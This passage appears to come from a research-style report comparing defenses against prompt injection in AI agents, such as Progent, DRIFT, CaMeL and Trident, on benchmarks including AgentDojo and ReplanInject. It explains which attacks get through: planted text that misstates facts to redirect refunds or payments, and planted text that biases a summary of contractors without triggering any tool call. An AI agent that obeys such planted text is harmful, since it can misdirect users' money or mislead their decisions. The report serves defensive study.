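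Each of the 90 cases specifies which source to rely on, so a careful agent can always find the right answer. The attacker's text may set a goal, as in ordinary injection, or misstate a rule, a consequence or a fact. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over five models.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
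| DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent gave almost no protection because it had to permit refunds, and nobody could write the correct amount into a rule before the agent had looked it up. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, it blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents proposed.

DRIFT did better because of its model that removes suspicious text, not because of its plan. That model alone cut attack success to 6.6% and let the agent complete 98.0% of tasks. It was much better at catching attacks that planted a goal, which succeeded 2.4% of the time, than attacks that misstated the current facts, which succeeded 12.1% of the time.

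CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks because its policies required amounts, recipients and similar values to come from trusted fields. Provenance labels are meant to provide this protection, and here it worked against attacks that contain no instruction, but it also left the agent nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies and labels themselves, so a more permissive set might have let the agent complete more tasks, but it might also have let in more false values.

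### What isolation adds to a resistant model

In the tests reported in *Trident*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defense. Adding the Trident defense reduced the share of tasks the model completed under attack from 86.8% to 82.4% and nearly tripled the cost of a run. If AgentDojo were the only evidence, isolation would not be worth its cost for any recent model.

Against the same undefended model, 12.9% of the attacks on ReplanInject succeeded, as did 11.1% of those in the task-tampering benchmark. In both, the attacker's text is part of the material the agent has been asked to use. In the runs where the model resisted, Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged manipulation most often when the text set a new goal, and least often when the text misstated the facts or their meaning. Training a model to distrust misplaced instructions does not teach it which source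 to trust on a question of fact, such as one about a refund.

On ReplanInject, Trident reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.4% with every request approved, and the agent completed more tasks under attack with Trident than without it. Isolation can still help, then, even when the standard benchmark has become too easy for a model. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so how much isolation helps them is unknown. Those models would presumably resist more of the attacks on their own, so isolation would prevent fewer on average.

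A limit enforced by software is useful even when attacks rarely succeed, because repeated attempts do not weaken it. If the payment tool accepts only accounts from the vendor records, another hundred attempts will not send money to a stranger's account, even if they all persuade the model. Such limits are most useful where one successful attack would do serious damage, as with payments, and least useful for an agent that only reads public pages.

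### Harm from text alone

Almost none of these tests count an attack that misleads the user without triggering any action. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare reviews of three contractors, and one contractor has planted text that makes the summary favor that firm. The agent calls only the tools the user expected and sends no payment or message, but the user reads the summary and hires the firm. A benchmark that checks only the agent's tool calls would record this as a successful defense.

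AgentDojo does count a few changes to the agent's written answer as successful attacks, and some of the successful attacks on AgentCap were of this kind. In 38 of the task-tampering benchmark's 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email or the note that closes a dispute, and a language model judges whether the text contains it. These texts are mostly arguments of tool calls, so a policy could inspect them, but no such check applies to an answer that goes only to the user.

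Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals, and *Trident* lists misleading summaries among the attacks it does not stop. Separating planning from reading may even remove a chance to notice such summaries. Trident's planner handles a summary as a value it cannot read, so it cannot compare the summary with other information it has. With provenance labels, the user could see that a summary draws on a page the contractor controls, but not which sentences in the summary are false.
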